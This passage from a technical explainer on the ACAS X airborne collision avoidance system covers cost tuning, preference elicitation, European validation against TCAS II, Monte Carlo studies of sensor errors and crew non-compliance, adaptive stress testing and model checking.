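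Tuning continued after the flight test. *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) reports figures that Michael Castle, an engineer working for the FAA, presented in June 2014, when the team had reached its twelfth formal run. With several sources of surveillance combined, the probability of an NMAC was 40 to 60% of that with TCAS, and the alert rate was 30 to 40% lower. The reduction in alerts was smaller than in 2013, but the two results are not directly comparable because the twelfth run was the first that the team tuned using satellite positions broadcast by aircraft.

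### Searching for the costs automatically

Each new set of costs requires a new table and a new round of simulations. Lepird's master's thesis, *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software* (2015), puts one evaluation at about 20 minutes on 512 networked computers. Many automatic search methods need thousands of evaluations, and 5,000 would take about ten weeks.

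Surrogate modelling needs far fewer evaluations. The computer evaluates a small number of settings, fits a fast statistical approximation to the results, and uses it to choose which setting to run through the slower evaluation next. Smith (2013), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, used this method to tune ACAS Xo for approaches to parallel runways 3,000 ft apart. TCAS alerts so frequently on such approaches that pilots often switch its RAs off. At San Francisco, parallel approaches produced 92.6% of the RAs that ground radars detected between October 2010 and March 2011.

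The logic had 46 adjustable parameters. Smith chose eight that seemed relevant, measured how strongly each affected the results, and kept five. He scored each setting by a single number, which the search tried to minimise:

Objective = 0.95 × risk ratio + 0.05 × nuisance alert rate

The nuisance alert rate is the share of encounters with an alert, counting only encounters in which no NMAC occurs with or without the system. Smith measured both quantities by simulating 100,000 encounters for each setting. He built the encounters from pairs of approaches recorded in poor visibility and made blunders, such as lining up with the wrong runway, far more common than they are in reality.

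He began with 40 settings spread evenly over the possible range and fitted a Kriging model to the results. Kriging was originally a method for estimating how much of a mineral lies between drill holes. For every untested setting it gives a predicted value ŷ and an uncertainty s, which grows with distance from the tested settings. The search then evaluates the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best value found so far, y*:

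E[I] = (y* − ŷ) · Φ(z) + s · φ(z), where z = (y* − ŷ) / s

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. In an example with invented numbers, the best objective so far is 0.0080. One candidate has a predicted value of 0.0078 and an uncertainty of 0.0001, so its expected improvement is 0.0002. Another has a worse prediction, 0.0085, but an uncertainty of 0.0020, so its expected improvement is nearly 0.0006. The search tries the second candidate because it is more likely to turn out much better than predicted.

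After 80 further evaluations, the best setting had a risk ratio of 0.0014 and a nuisance alert rate of 12.9%, compared with 0.0049 and 35.8% for TCAS. Of 1,429 NMACs that would have happened without a system, two remained with ACAS Xo and seven with TCAS. In both ACAS Xo cases, the aircraft converged slowly near the ground, where the system issues no alerts. Reversals occurred in 236 encounters with ACAS Xo and 2,283 with TCAS.

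Smith then put each parameter back to its value in ACAS Xa, one at a time. He gives the ACAS Xa settings only as percentage differences, so the second column is calculated from those:

| Parameter | ACAS Xa | Tuned | Risk ratio with the ACAS Xa value | Nuisance alert rate with the ACAS Xa value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a first alert | 0.0025 | 0.0038 | 0.0014 | 20.5% |
| Time for which alerts may continue once the aircraft are close horizontally | 3 s | 5 s | 0.0070 | 10.7% |
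| Horizontal distance that the logic treats as a conflict | 1,000 ft | 278 ft | 0 | 51.6% |
| Vertical distance that the logic treats as a conflict | 100 ft | 90 ft | 0.0014 | 24.1% |
| Range at which a special calculation for slowly closing aircraft begins | 3,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 0 | 70.9% |

Only one of the five is the price of an event. The others change how the logic defines danger or when it acts.

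Unlike the 2013 paper, Smith's thesis also reports tests on encounters not used in the tuning. In a set of more realistic approaches without deliberate blunders, three of 156 NMACs remained with ACAS Xo and 17 with TCAS, and the nuisance alert rates were 4.2% and 18.1% respectively. But in one simulation where an aircraft turned towards its neighbour at 3° per second, ACAS Xo alerted about a second too late, and the two passed 63 ft apart vertically. The settings also suit only the runway spacing Smith used. At equal altitude, the logic alerts when the other aircraft is within 2,125 ft, so on runways 2,000 ft apart it could alert on perfectly flown approaches.

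### Asking experts to compare designs

The automatic search depends on the weights of 95% and 5%. Smith chose them by repeating the whole search with other weights and comparing the best settings:

| Weight on risk ratio / nuisance rate | Remaining NMACs (of 1,429) | Nuisance alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| 97.5% / 2.5% | 1 | 17.0% |
| 95% / 5% | 2 | 12.9% |
| 92.5% / 7.5% | 3 | 13.1% |
| 90% / 10% | 3 | 12.8% |
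| 85% / 15% | 4 | 11.6% |
| 80% / 20% | 8 | 10.3% |

He judged that preventing one more NMAC was not worth raising the nuisance alert rate from 12.9% to 17.0%, and he checked the choice against his own ranking of the settings by overall performance. The table also shows that 120 evaluations do not guarantee finding the best setting, because the search with weights of 92.5% and 7.5% ended at a setting worse on both measures than the one found with 95% and 5%.

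Preference elicitation works out the weights by asking an aviation expert which of two designs is better, because few people could say directly whether the weight on the risk ratio should be 90% or 95%. Suppose an expert prefers a design with two NMACs and a nuisance rate of 12.9% to one with one NMAC and a rate of 17.0%. If the expert's preferences follow a weighted sum of the two measures, the weight on the risk ratio must be below about 98%. If the expert also prefers the first design to one with eight NMACs and a rate of 10.3%, the weight must be above about 86%. Further comparisons would narrow this range.

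Lepird, Owen and Kochenderfer (2015), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation for Multiobjective Engineering Design Optimization*, treat the weights as uncertain and use each of an expert's answers to make some weights more probable and others less. Experts make mistakes and contradict themselves, so permanently ruling out weights after each answer could leave none. According to Lepird et al., their method gets close to an expert's true preferences faster than existing ones.

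Lepird then collected comparisons from aviation experts around the world and used the resulting weights in a surrogate search for ACAS X settings. He reports that this gave a solution better tailored to the experts' needs. A design optimised for a set of weights will almost automatically score well on them, so a better test is whether the experts prefer it when they see it next to the alternatives. Katz and colleagues list the FAA, the European air traffic research programme, equipment makers and pilot associations among those whose preferences matter. These groups may well want different things, in which case a single set of weights has to favour some of them over others.

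For traffic advisories, Lepird used no weights at first. He used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best designs found so far, to map the designs in which no measure can improve without another getting worse. He saw from the map where the logic itself was limiting performance, and after he changed the logic, the advisories improved on every measure.

### What the costs mean

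In the 2013 development version, a first alert costs 0.0025 and an NMAC costs 1. Castle told an audience in 2014 that the team could "play with these relative weights" until the system behaved as they wanted, so the ratio may not mean that the designers considered one NMAC as bad as 400 alerts. He compared tuning ACAS X to turning three knobs on a radio, and the costs in the table were only one of them.

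Several of the settings make no sense as statements of what matters. The infinite cost on a second reversal corrects for the model's assumption that crews will follow each new instruction, when real crews would be confused after the third. Taken literally, it means that any risk of collision is better than changing direction twice, which presumably nobody believes. Smith's tuned logic treats aircraft as in conflict only when they are within 278 ft horizontally, although he still counted every approach within 500 ft as an NMAC when he scored the results.

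The vertical distance is an even clearer case. Smith's trials with distances of 28, 39, 66 and 91 ft gave identical results when the other settings were the same or nearly the same, but increasing the distance from 90 to 100 ft almost doubled the nuisance alert rate. The altitude grid probably explains this, because a larger distance has no effect until it includes another grid point.

In the tuning objective in Smith's thesis, one NMAC counts as much as a rise of 1.3 percentage points in the nuisance alert rate, or about 1,300 unnecessary alerts in his 100,000 encounters. The tuned logic assigns each alert a cost of 0.0038. If an NMAC costs 1, as in the other versions, it counts as much as about 260 alerts, so the logic penalises alerts, relative to NMACs, about five times as heavily as the objective does. Smith searched only alert costs between 0.0025 and 0.005, so he could not have found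 one that matched the objective. But the best value lay well inside that range, which suggests that a cost higher than the objective implies was useful. It may have compensated for the model's random accelerations, which exaggerate the danger when real aircraft hold a steady course.

The costs are not arbitrary, because the cost of an alert sets how much the alert must be expected to lower the risk before the system issues it. Designers can adjust this cost until the alert rate is acceptable, without deciding what an NMAC is worth. The cost also gives an estimate of how many NMACs are prevented by the alerts that barely meet the threshold. The actual number is an empirical question, and the estimate is only as good as the model's description of real traffic.

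People make the value judgements elsewhere, when they decide what to measure, which deficiencies to fix first and what counts as good enough. Requiring ACAS X to match TCAS on every measure carries over the balance that TCAS's designers struck, including any mistakes in it. The team did not apply this requirement strictly, since it accepted more strengthened advisories in return for milder first alerts. That may well have been the right decision, but the paper presents it as an explanation of a result, and no cost in the table records it.

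The list of costs is therefore a poor guide to how ACAS X balances safety against needless alerts, and the measured results and the encounters behind them are a better one. The expected costs in the table are also poor estimates of risk, because they add the probability of an NMAC to costs that the team adjusted for other reasons. Designers also can't reuse a cost from one version in another and expect the same balance. When Smith's logic used the ACAS Xa alert cost but was otherwise tuned for parallel approaches, it prevented exactly as many NMACs as before and gave 60% more needless alerts.

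## Tests on European traffic and with imperfect pilot response

The 2013 results came from the same kinds of US encounters the team used for tuning, and the simulated crews followed every instruction. Logic tuned this way could do worse in other airspace or with real crews.

SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, tested the development versions as the FAA released them, from Run 11 to Run 15.4. Its 2019 summary, *ACAS Xa European acceptability framework*, covers 17 computer simulations and one trial with pilots. In the trial, airline and test pilots received 12 RAs on a simulated flight from Paris to London and back. They found the RAs satisfactory apart from one that came too late. In the computer simulations, Run 15.4 reduced the risk of collision by 16% if every airliner carried it. It also cut alerts by 90% in encounters where one aircraft levels off 1,000 ft from another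 in level flight.

The researchers also sent the FAA a list of concerns. Compared with TCAS II, Run 15.4 left twice as many very close encounters without an RA that told the crew to change their vertical speed. It also produced more altitude crossings and more complicated sequences of RAs, so its benefits depended more on crews following instructions faithfully. It seldom weakened an RA once the danger had eased, which could carry an aircraft far from its assigned altitude.

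### Criteria written in advance

The largest European test compares a later revision of ACAS Xa, Change Proposal 1 (CP1), with TCAS II version 7.1. The results are in EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022).

SESAR had set its criteria for a new system in 2015. Ten "priority 1" criteria were absolute requirements, while good results elsewhere could make up for failing a "priority 2" criterion. For example, the risk ratio had to be at least 5% lower than with TCAS II, both when crews complied and when one of them did not, and there had to be at least 5% fewer RAs. The system also had to issue a corrective RA, one that requires a change of vertical speed, in at least 95% of very close encounters. An encounter counts as very close if the aircraft pass within 0.5 nautical miles and 400 ft of each other in a terminal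 area, or within 1 nautical mile and 600 ft at cruising heights. Setting such thresholds in advance makes it harder to pick flattering measures afterwards.

EUROCONTROL's analysts searched for any measure on which the new system, ACAS Xa, was significantly worse, rather than trying to prove that it was better. This approach was more likely to reveal a fault, although finding none would not have proved that none existed.

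The encounters came from 12 million flight hours of radar data, recorded over nine countries in 2015 and 2016 and on one day in 2018. The analysts used them to build a statistical encounter model by much the same method as Lincoln Laboratory's, but where the radar had recorded an RA, they first removed its effect on the aircraft's path. The model therefore avoids the problem with the US recordings, in which crews may already have moved out of the way.

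They used three sets of encounters:

| Set | Number of encounters | Used to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled, aircraft passing within 500 ft horizontally | 9,000,000 | Safety |
| Modelled, aircraft passing within 5 nautical miles | 200,000 | Alerts |
| Recorded by radar | 1,628 | Alerts |

The simulated crews reacted after five seconds to a first RA and after two and a half to a later one.

### Fewer alerts and fewer collisions

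| Measure | TCAS II | ACAS Xa CP1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, all crews comply | 0.049 | 0.037–0.042 | −16% to −24% |
| Risk ratio, both aircraft equipped, one crew ignores its RAs | 0.039 | 0.021 | −47% |
| RAs in the radar encounters | 1,624 | 638 | −60% |
| Radar encounters with an RA | 1,376 | 572 | −58% |

The range in the first row depends on whether the other aircraft broadcasts its satellite position. If it does, ACAS Xa can track it more accurately, and the gain is 24%.

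Almost all of this gain comes from encounters in which only one aircraft carries a collision avoidance system. Without any system, the simulated encounters would have produced 3,835 NMACs, about 2,280 of them between aircraft that would otherwise both be equipped. Only about four of those remain with either system, so the choice of system makes practically no difference to safety for two airliners whose crews both comply. When only one aircraft is equipped, the totals imply that about 185 NMACs remain with TCAS II and between 140 and 160 with ACAS Xa.

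The reduction in alerts is much larger than the 5% that SESAR required. RAs fell most, by 86%, where one aircraft levels off 1,000 ft from another, which EUROCONTROL describes as the main cause of unwanted RAs in Europe. They fell by only 50% against aircraft without a collision avoidance system, most of which probably do not broadcast their positions.

The modelled encounters gave a smaller overall reduction, about 45%. When the two figures disagree, EUROCONTROL generally prefers the radar one, because a model can distort the encounters. But it describes removing the effects of past RAs only from the encounters it fed into the model. If the recorded tracks still contain crews' responses to those RAs, they have the same problem as the US recordings, and 45% may be more accurate.

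### Encounters in which TCAS was silent

The US recordings used for tuning contain only encounters in which TCAS II alerted, which can exaggerate a new logic's reduction in alerts.

Suppose TCAS II alerts in 100 encounters, and a new logic alerts in 40 of these and in 30 others. The recordings would show a reduction of 60%, but the true reduction would be 30%.

The European analysts avoided this by starting from 1.6 million pairs of aircraft that had come near each other, whether or not anyone had received an alert. They filtered out the pairs too far apart to matter, simulated both systems on the rest, and kept every encounter in which either system issued an alert.

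TCAS II alerted in 1,376 of the 1,628 encounters, so at most 252 triggered only the version of ACAS Xa in the table above. The number may be lower because the analysts ran ACAS Xa in several configurations, and some of the 252 may have triggered only one of the others. If all 252 triggered the version in the table, that version alerted in only 320 of the encounters that triggered TCAS II. A set collected from TCAS alerts would then have shown a 77% reduction in alerts instead of 58%.

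The same effect must have inflated the reductions reported in 2013, though nobody can say by how much without the missing encounters.

### Where ACAS Xa did worse

Two of the ten priority 1 criteria were at least partly outside their limits. ACAS Xa also did worse than TCAS II on several lesser measures:

| Measure | TCAS II | ACAS Xa CP1 |
|---|---|---|
| Very close encounters with a corrective RA, out of 86 | 84 | 73 |
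| Risk ratio between 5,000 and 13,500 ft, both aircraft equipped | 0.0036 | 0.0040–0.0046 |
| RAs without a TA at least 5 s earlier, other aircraft unequipped | 71 | 104 |
| Departures of more than 300 ft from the flight path, other aircraft unequipped | 71 | 99 |
| RAs to aircraft levelling off 1,000 ft from another at less than 1,500 ft/min | 1 | 6 |

ACAS Xa issued a corrective RA in 85% of the 86 very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS II and a required 95%. In all the encounters where it did not, the aircraft converged very slowly. If the analysts drew the 86 only from encounters that triggered at least one system, they missed those in which neither system alerted, and both percentages are too high.

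The loss between 5,000 and 13,500 ft is small but significant at the 99% level, based on 6.6 million simulated encounters between equipped aircraft in this band. The analysts traced it to vertical chases, in which one aircraft climbs or descends after another. ACAS Xa sometimes told a crew to level off after crossing the other aircraft's altitude, which left the two much closer together than they would otherwise have been. Between equipped aircraft, this happened only when the one with ACAS Xa had the lower transponder address and so chose its direction first.

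A late TA matters because its purpose is to get the crew ready for an RA. Against unequipped aircraft, the number of RAs without a timely TA rose by 46% while the total number of RAs halved, so the share without proper warning roughly tripled. Between two equipped aircraft the number fell from 187 to 66. (The summary table gives this as a 35% reduction, apparently because 66 is 35% of 187. The reduction is 65%.)

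Only six RAs went to slow-moving aircraft, but they undermine ICAO's advice on how to avoid triggering an RA. ICAO recommends that pilots who know of nearby traffic reduce their vertical speed to less than 1,500 ft/min in the last 1,000 ft before levelling off.

EUROCONTROL gives conflicting results on how often ACAS Xa will tell an aircraft already in level flight to climb or descend, which would matter to crews. Its text states that the model results suggest this will happen more often than with TCAS II, but its summary table shows it happening about a third less often. EUROCONTROL recommends watching for such events in service.

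Some of SESAR's earlier concerns no longer applied. Crossings fell by 43% in the modelled encounters and very complex sequences by 71%. Strengthened RAs, which had increased slightly in 2013, fell by 73%. Part of the improvement over Run 15.4 may come from the newer encounter model rather than the revised logic. Reversals fell by about four fifths in encounters between equipped aircraft but rose by more than a third in encounters with unequipped ones.

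The validation did not cover encounters with three or more aircraft, where the 2013 version had its weakest results. European radar had recorded too few of these encounters to build a reliable model, so the analysts relied on US simulations, in which ACAS Xa did better than TCAS II.

### Why EUROCONTROL recommended it anyway

EUROCONTROL recommended accepting CP1 for European operations. It required the new system to be no worse on average and not seriously worse anywhere, and it used the 2015 criteria as a guide. SESAR had written those criteria to steer development and had said that they did not specifically address deployment.

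The criteria allow a marginal loss in the altitude band if the overall benefit is substantial. EUROCONTROL also compared this loss with the gain when one crew does not comply. In this band, ACAS Xa raises the risk ratio by at most 0.001 if both crews follow their RAs and lowers it by 0.018 if one does not. The gain outweighs the loss if one crew fails to comply in more than about 1 in 18 encounters.

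Real crews fail more often than that. If each crew independently ignores its RAs 10% of the time, exactly one of the two fails to comply in 18% of encounters. However, the 0.018 is the average gain over all altitudes, while the 0.001 applies to a single band, so the argument is sound only if ACAS Xa gives a similar gain within that band. A related test gives some support. It used encounters modelled on the Überlingen collision, in which two aircraft follow each other up or down and one crew ignores its RAs. The risk ratio was about 70% lower with ACAS Xa than with TCAS II.

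The very close encounters are harder to excuse, because the criteria contain no similar allowance for them. The US and European groups drafting the standard discussed the shortfall and agreed to accept it in return for fewer alerts and a lower collision risk. In the safety simulations, the missing alerts in slow encounters did not lead to more collisions overall. The trade is reasonable, but the groups made it after seeing the result, on a criterion that SESAR had called a requirement. EUROCONTROL recommended that training material tell crews that some very close encounters will not produce an RA and that a TA will not always come in time.

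The larger departures from the flight path might cause an aircraft to run into a third one. Fewer than 1% of RA encounters involve two threats at once, so the analysts expected less than one additional RA of this kind in 12 million flight hours. They also recommended monitoring ACAS Xa from its first day in service and considering whether to encourage operators of smaller aircraft to broadcast their positions.

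### When small errors change the advisory

The safety figures in the validation depend on how the analysts treated altimeter errors. Each aircraft's altimeter may be wrong by a constant amount throughout an encounter. Analysts usually simulate the encounter once without this error, take the vertical distance at closest approach, and then calculate the probability that the true distance was under 100 ft. Suppose the simulated aircraft pass 300 ft apart vertically at 12,000 ft, where the typical altimeter error is 54 ft. The typical error in the difference between two altimeters is about 76 ft, so the chance of an actual NMAC is about 0.4%.

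This assumes that an altimeter error changes the measured distance but not the advisory. In 2019 Sybert Stroeve of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and colleagues showed that averaging many simulations with random errors can give a significantly different result from a single simulation without errors. Stroeve then measured the difference for both systems in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats each encounter many times with randomly drawn errors.

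In one of his encounters, two aircraft on straight paths converge, and only the first aircraft's crew respond to TCAS II. In one run, TCAS II issues RAs to level off, climb and level off again, and the aircraft pass 1,380 ft apart. In another, with different sensor errors, it issues RAs to maintain descent and then increase it, and the aircraft pass 53 ft apart. Of 20 runs of this encounter, 13 ended in an NMAC with TCAS II and five with ACAS Xa.

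He generated sets of 50,000 encounters that would end in an NMAC without any system, with and without turns and changes of vertical speed, and simulated each encounter 20 times. Both aircraft carried the same system and could not use satellite positions. The table gives the NMACs that remained per million runs when every crew complied:

| Encounters with | System | Usual method | Errors simulated | Underestimate |
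|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns only | TCAS II | 1,960 | 2,080 | 6% |
| | ACAS Xa | 35 | 47 | 26% |
| Changes of vertical speed only | TCAS II | 1,700 | 1,800 | 6% |
| | ACAS Xa | 1,380 | 1,600 | 14% |
| Both | TCAS II | 3,600 | 3,930 | 8% |
| | ACAS Xa | 3,110 | 3,430 | 9% |

On straight paths, almost no NMACs remained with either system.

The usual method, adding altimeter errors after the simulation, was too optimistic for both systems, and more so for ACAS Xa, which can distort the comparison. For encounters with changes of vertical speed, it gives ACAS Xa 19% fewer NMACs than TCAS II, while including the errors in the simulation gives 11%. With turns as well, the advantage is about 13% either way. The CP1 validation analysts also added the errors afterwards, so their safety gain of 16 to 24% may be somewhat too high. Stroeve's results can't be used to correct that figure, because he drew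 speeds, turns and climb rates evenly from fixed ranges, and real encounters are mostly simpler.

He offers two explanations for the larger error with ACAS Xa, but tested neither. The designers may have tuned the costs against estimates made by the usual method, fitting the logic to those estimates. They may also have left some sensor errors out of the tuning, whereas the cruder rules of TCAS II were never fitted closely enough to any set of conditions to depend on it.

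He draws no final conclusion about which system is better. The ACAS Xa he simulated was a development version based on the 2018 standard with some later modifications. The standard has since changed. According to *Open Consultation ED-256A Vol. II* (2022), a draft from EUROCAE, the European body for avionics standards, the revision would include change proposals gathered during early implementations.

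### Crews who do not comply

Stroeve also varied how crews respond. In one version, each crew ignores the first RA with a probability of 10% and then ignores every later one too. In another, a crew that ignored the first RA follows the next with a probability of 90%, as a pilot might who reconsiders when the instruction changes. In both versions the reaction time and the strength of the manoeuvre vary. The table shows how many of 10,000 encounters that would otherwise be NMACs still end in one:

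| Encounters with | System | All crews comply, standard timing | 10% ignore the first RA but may reconsider | 10% ignore every RA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | TCAS II | 0.01 | 12 | 111 |
| | ACAS Xa | 0 | 14 | 103 |
| Turns only | TCAS II | 21 | 39 | 134 |
| | ACAS Xa | 0.5 | 31 | 119 |
| Changes of vertical speed only | TCAS II | 18 | 47 | 163 |
| | ACAS Xa | 16 | 43 | 154 |
| Both | TCAS II | 39 | 76 | 195 |
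| | ACAS Xa | 34 | 95 | 211 |

In the last column, replacing TCAS II with ACAS Xa raises or lowers the number by at most 16, while persuading crews to reconsider would lower it by 88 to 119.

Part of this result follows from the assumptions. If each crew independently ignores every RA in 10% of encounters, both do so in 1%, and no logic can prevent those 100 NMACs. Pilots report a non-compliance rate close to 10% across all RAs, but measured non-compliance with climbs and descents is much higher. Nobody knows whether two crews in the same encounter fail to comply independently. A higher rate would make crew response matter even more. Measurements in Europe suggest that crews comply better with later RAs than with the first, so the version in which they may reconsider is probably more realistic.

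When one crew never responded and the other always did, ACAS Xa had 53% fewer NMACs than TCAS II on straight paths and 28% fewer with vertical speed changes alone. The two were nearly equal with turns alone, and ACAS Xa had 20% more NMACs with both turns and vertical speed changes. These results are compatible with the 47% gain in the European validation, since straight paths are far more common in real traffic, but the gain does not extend to every kind of encounter.

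Even when all crews complied, variation in their delays and accelerations increased NMACs in the encounters with manoeuvres, by 13% to 30% with TCAS II and by 34% to 500% with ACAS Xa. The 500% rise was from a very small number, about 0.5 per 10,000, to about 3. In encounters with both turns and changes of vertical speed, the rise was enough to make ACAS Xa perform slightly worse than TCAS II.

Van Beek's (2021) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa*, reached similar results. She varied the geometry of encounters step by step and ran each one 10,000 times with random errors. ACAS Xa generally had fewer NMACs than TCAS II and left more vertical distance between aircraft. But when she doubled the crew's average response delay or the typical altimeter error, the probability of an NMAC with ACAS Xa roughly doubled, while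 TCAS II was generally less sensitive. The thesis is not fully independent evidence, because Stroeve was one of its supervisors and she used the same simulator.

ACAS Xa keeps nearly the same displays and voice announcements as TCAS II, so it does little to make an individual instruction easier to follow. Stroeve points to training and to a function on some Airbus aircraft that lets the autopilot fly the RA.

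## Rare failures, flight trials and entry into service

A risk ratio is an average over many encounters, so it does not show whether the remaining NMACs share a cause that the designers could remove. Running more random simulations is a slow way to find out, because NMACs are so rare. Several groups therefore searched directly for failures of ACAS X during its development.

### Searching for the most likely failure

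In adaptive stress testing, a program controls everything random in a simulated encounter, such as when a pilot starts to climb and how tightly an aircraft turns, and tries to cause an NMAC. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X as members of the validation team. Causing an NMAC is often easy, since an aircraft can always swerve into another at the last moment, but such a case is too improbable to be of much use to a designer. The program therefore looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in an NMAC.

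The search is itself a Markov decision process, in which the program chooses the disturbances and ACAS X is part of the environment. It uses reinforcement learning, which improves decisions by trial and error according to a reward:

| Moment | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each second of the encounter | Logarithm of how probable the disturbance was |
| End of the encounter, with an NMAC | A fixed bonus |
| End of the encounter, without an NMAC | Minus the distance at closest approach |

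Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among paths that end in an NMAC, the most probable one has the highest total. In an invented example, one such path has nine ordinary movements with a probability of 0.5 each and one abrupt manoeuvre with a probability of 0.001. Another has ten slightly unusual movements with a probability of 0.2 each. The first path has a probability of about 2 in a million and the second about 1 in 10 million, so the first scores higher. The penalty for distance guides the search before the program has found any NMAC, because a miss of 300 ft scores better than one of 3,000 ft.

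The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program. Lee and colleagues could restart it and step it forward in time, but they could not read its internal state or set it directly, so they controlled only the seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search can return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that led there.

To decide which seed to try next, the program keeps the average total reward Q that followed each seed at a given moment and picks the seed with the highest value of

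Q + c · √(ln N / n)

N is the number of times the search has reached that moment, n is the number of times it has tried the seed there, and c, which was 100 in these tests, sets how much the search explores. Suppose the search has reached a moment 100 times. One seed, tried 60 times, has an average of −300, and another, tried 10 times, has an average of −330. The formula gives −272 for the first and −262 for the second, so the program tries the second again despite its lower average. Given the same computing time on a laptop, this search found more NMACs as the time increased, while random simulation found none.

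### What the search found

In these simulations every aircraft carried ACAS X, the sensors had no noise, and crews followed each instruction exactly, five seconds after a first RA and three seconds after a later one. TAs had no effect. The only randomness was in how pilots flew when not following an RA and in how they turned or changed speed.

Lee and colleagues searched for NMACs in encounters flown with a version of ACAS X called Run 13. They found NMACs in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. These proportions can't be read as risks, because the encounters started in positions likely to lead to a conflict and the search then steered them towards one. Where the search found no NMAC, it is unclear whether none was possible or the search missed it.

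Several of the two-aircraft failures came from timing. In one, the system told a crew to climb while their aircraft was above the other. During the five seconds before they reacted, the aircraft crossed in altitude, so theirs began climbing from below. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but the crew's delay in responding again left too little time. In others, one aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate, or a level aircraft suddenly accelerated vertically towards the other just before they passed. ACAS X could guard against the sudden manoeuvre by alerting earlier, but it would then also alert in the many encounters where nobody manoeuvres. Lee and colleagues consider these cases too rare to justify the extra alerts, and a TA would make them rarer by drawing the crew's attention to the traffic.

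The most instructive failure involved three aircraft, which ACAS X coordinates in pairs. The two aircraft in each pair settle which will pass above the other. Usually the results put the three in order, with A above B and C, and B above C. Only B then receives conflicting messages, so it stays level while A climbs and C descends. But the results can also put A above B, B above C and C above A. All three then receive conflicting messages and are told to fly at the same vertical rate, so they converge without gaining any vertical separation.

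The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, and the TCAS developers were working on it too. The probability density of this encounter was 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, against 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the altitude crossing above, so it appears to require flying that is much less unusual. All these encounters began with three aircraft heading for the same point at the same time, and the densities do not include the chance of that happening.

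### Averages and exceptions

For the overall performance, Lee and colleagues reproduce results of simulations by Lincoln Laboratory that the FAA presented in 2018. They compare TCAS II version 7.1 with a later development version of ACAS Xa, numbered 0.10.3:

| Measure | Encounters | TCAS II | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an NMAC, US encounter model | 5,956,128 | 0.000218 | 0.000174 | 20% |
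| Probability of an NMAC, second set (SAVAL) | 75,173,906 | 0.000436 | 0.000363 | 17% |
| Probability of an NMAC, third set (SA01) | 100,000 | 0.0411 | 0.0187 | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Corrective alerts, level aircraft 500 ft apart | 175,184 | 14,912 | 9,919 | 33% |
| Altitude crossings | 293,101 | 3,196 | 1,582 | 51% |
| Reversals | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

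The published reduction in the first row is 19.57%, but the two probabilities give 20%. The last four rows come from recorded US encounters in which TCAS had alerted, so, like the 2013 results, they probably exaggerate the reduction in alerts. The safety gain is largest in the third set, where NMACs were 100 to 200 times as common as in the other two.

These gains are smaller than those from 2013, when the risk ratio, for example, fell by 59%. The encounters and the simulated surveillance may differ, so the figures do not prove that the system got worse over five years of further development. But the later figures are better estimates for the system that RTCA approved, and they are closer to the gains found in the European validation.

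An average gain is compatible with ACAS X doing worse in particular encounters, and Lee and colleagues searched for those as well. They ran ACAS X and TCAS II in parallel from the same starting positions and with the same seeds. The program earned a reward for an NMAC with one system and a penalty for an NMAC with the other. For each of 2,700 starting positions, they kept the ten best paths:

| NMAC with | No NMAC with | Starting positions that led to one | Paths with one, out of 27,000 |
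|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS II | 10 | 28 |
| TCAS II | ACAS X | 22 | 39 |

Paths from one starting position can be variants of the same encounter, so the number of starting positions is the better measure. Both counts reflect how easily the program found failures, and neither is an estimate of risk.

In one encounter that only ACAS X failed, two aircraft approached each other at vertical speeds of more than 70 ft per second (4,200 ft/min). ACAS X instructed both to level off. At that speed, an aircraft travels 350 ft in the five seconds before the pilot reacts and about 300 ft more while levelling off at a quarter of a g, so the two together needed about 1,300 ft to level off. They crossed in altitude before they could comply. ACAS X then strengthened its instructions in the original directions, which brought them back together. TCAS II issued no RA and the aircraft passed safely, so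 ACAS X seems to have induced the NMAC.

In two other examples, TCAS II resolved the encounter because it alerted earlier than ACAS X. In one, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 ft per second. In the other, two aircraft tightened their turns towards each other, and ACAS X issued its advisories only nine seconds before the NMAC. Lee and colleagues attribute failures at high vertical speeds partly to the late alerts that keep ACAS X's alert rate down. Reducing unnecessary alerts therefore increases the risk in some encounters, even though the average risk fell.

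Most of the encounters that only TCAS II failed went wrong in a different way. TCAS II changed its advisory at the wrong moment, for instance by ordering a crossing and then reversing it just before the aircraft crossed. In a nearly head-on encounter, delayed responses to successive RAs made the aircraft cross in altitude three times. ACAS X alerted slightly earlier and kept to one direction. Lee and colleagues suspect that its better tracker helped, since both systems had to estimate the other aircraft's vertical speed from altitudes rounded to 25 ft.

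None of these searches included crews that ignore an RA, although non-compliance is the largest source of remaining risk in Stroeve's simulations. The searches also left out altimeter errors, which can change the sequence of advisories.

### Calculating the risk from every state

A search can miss failures, but probabilistic model checking calculates the probability of an event from every state of a model. In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) used it on a version of ACAS X that Lincoln Laboratory had published, because they had no access to the current one.

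The calculation resembles the one that produces the cost table, but the action in each state is now fixed as the one with the lowest cost. The computer works backwards from the last second, averaging the probability of an NMAC over the possible next states.

Among all starting states 40 seconds before the aircraft meet, the highest probability of an NMAC was 0.000692. When pilots were assumed to always react at once, it fell to 0.000000023, about 30,000 times lower. Nearly all the risk in the model therefore comes from late responses.

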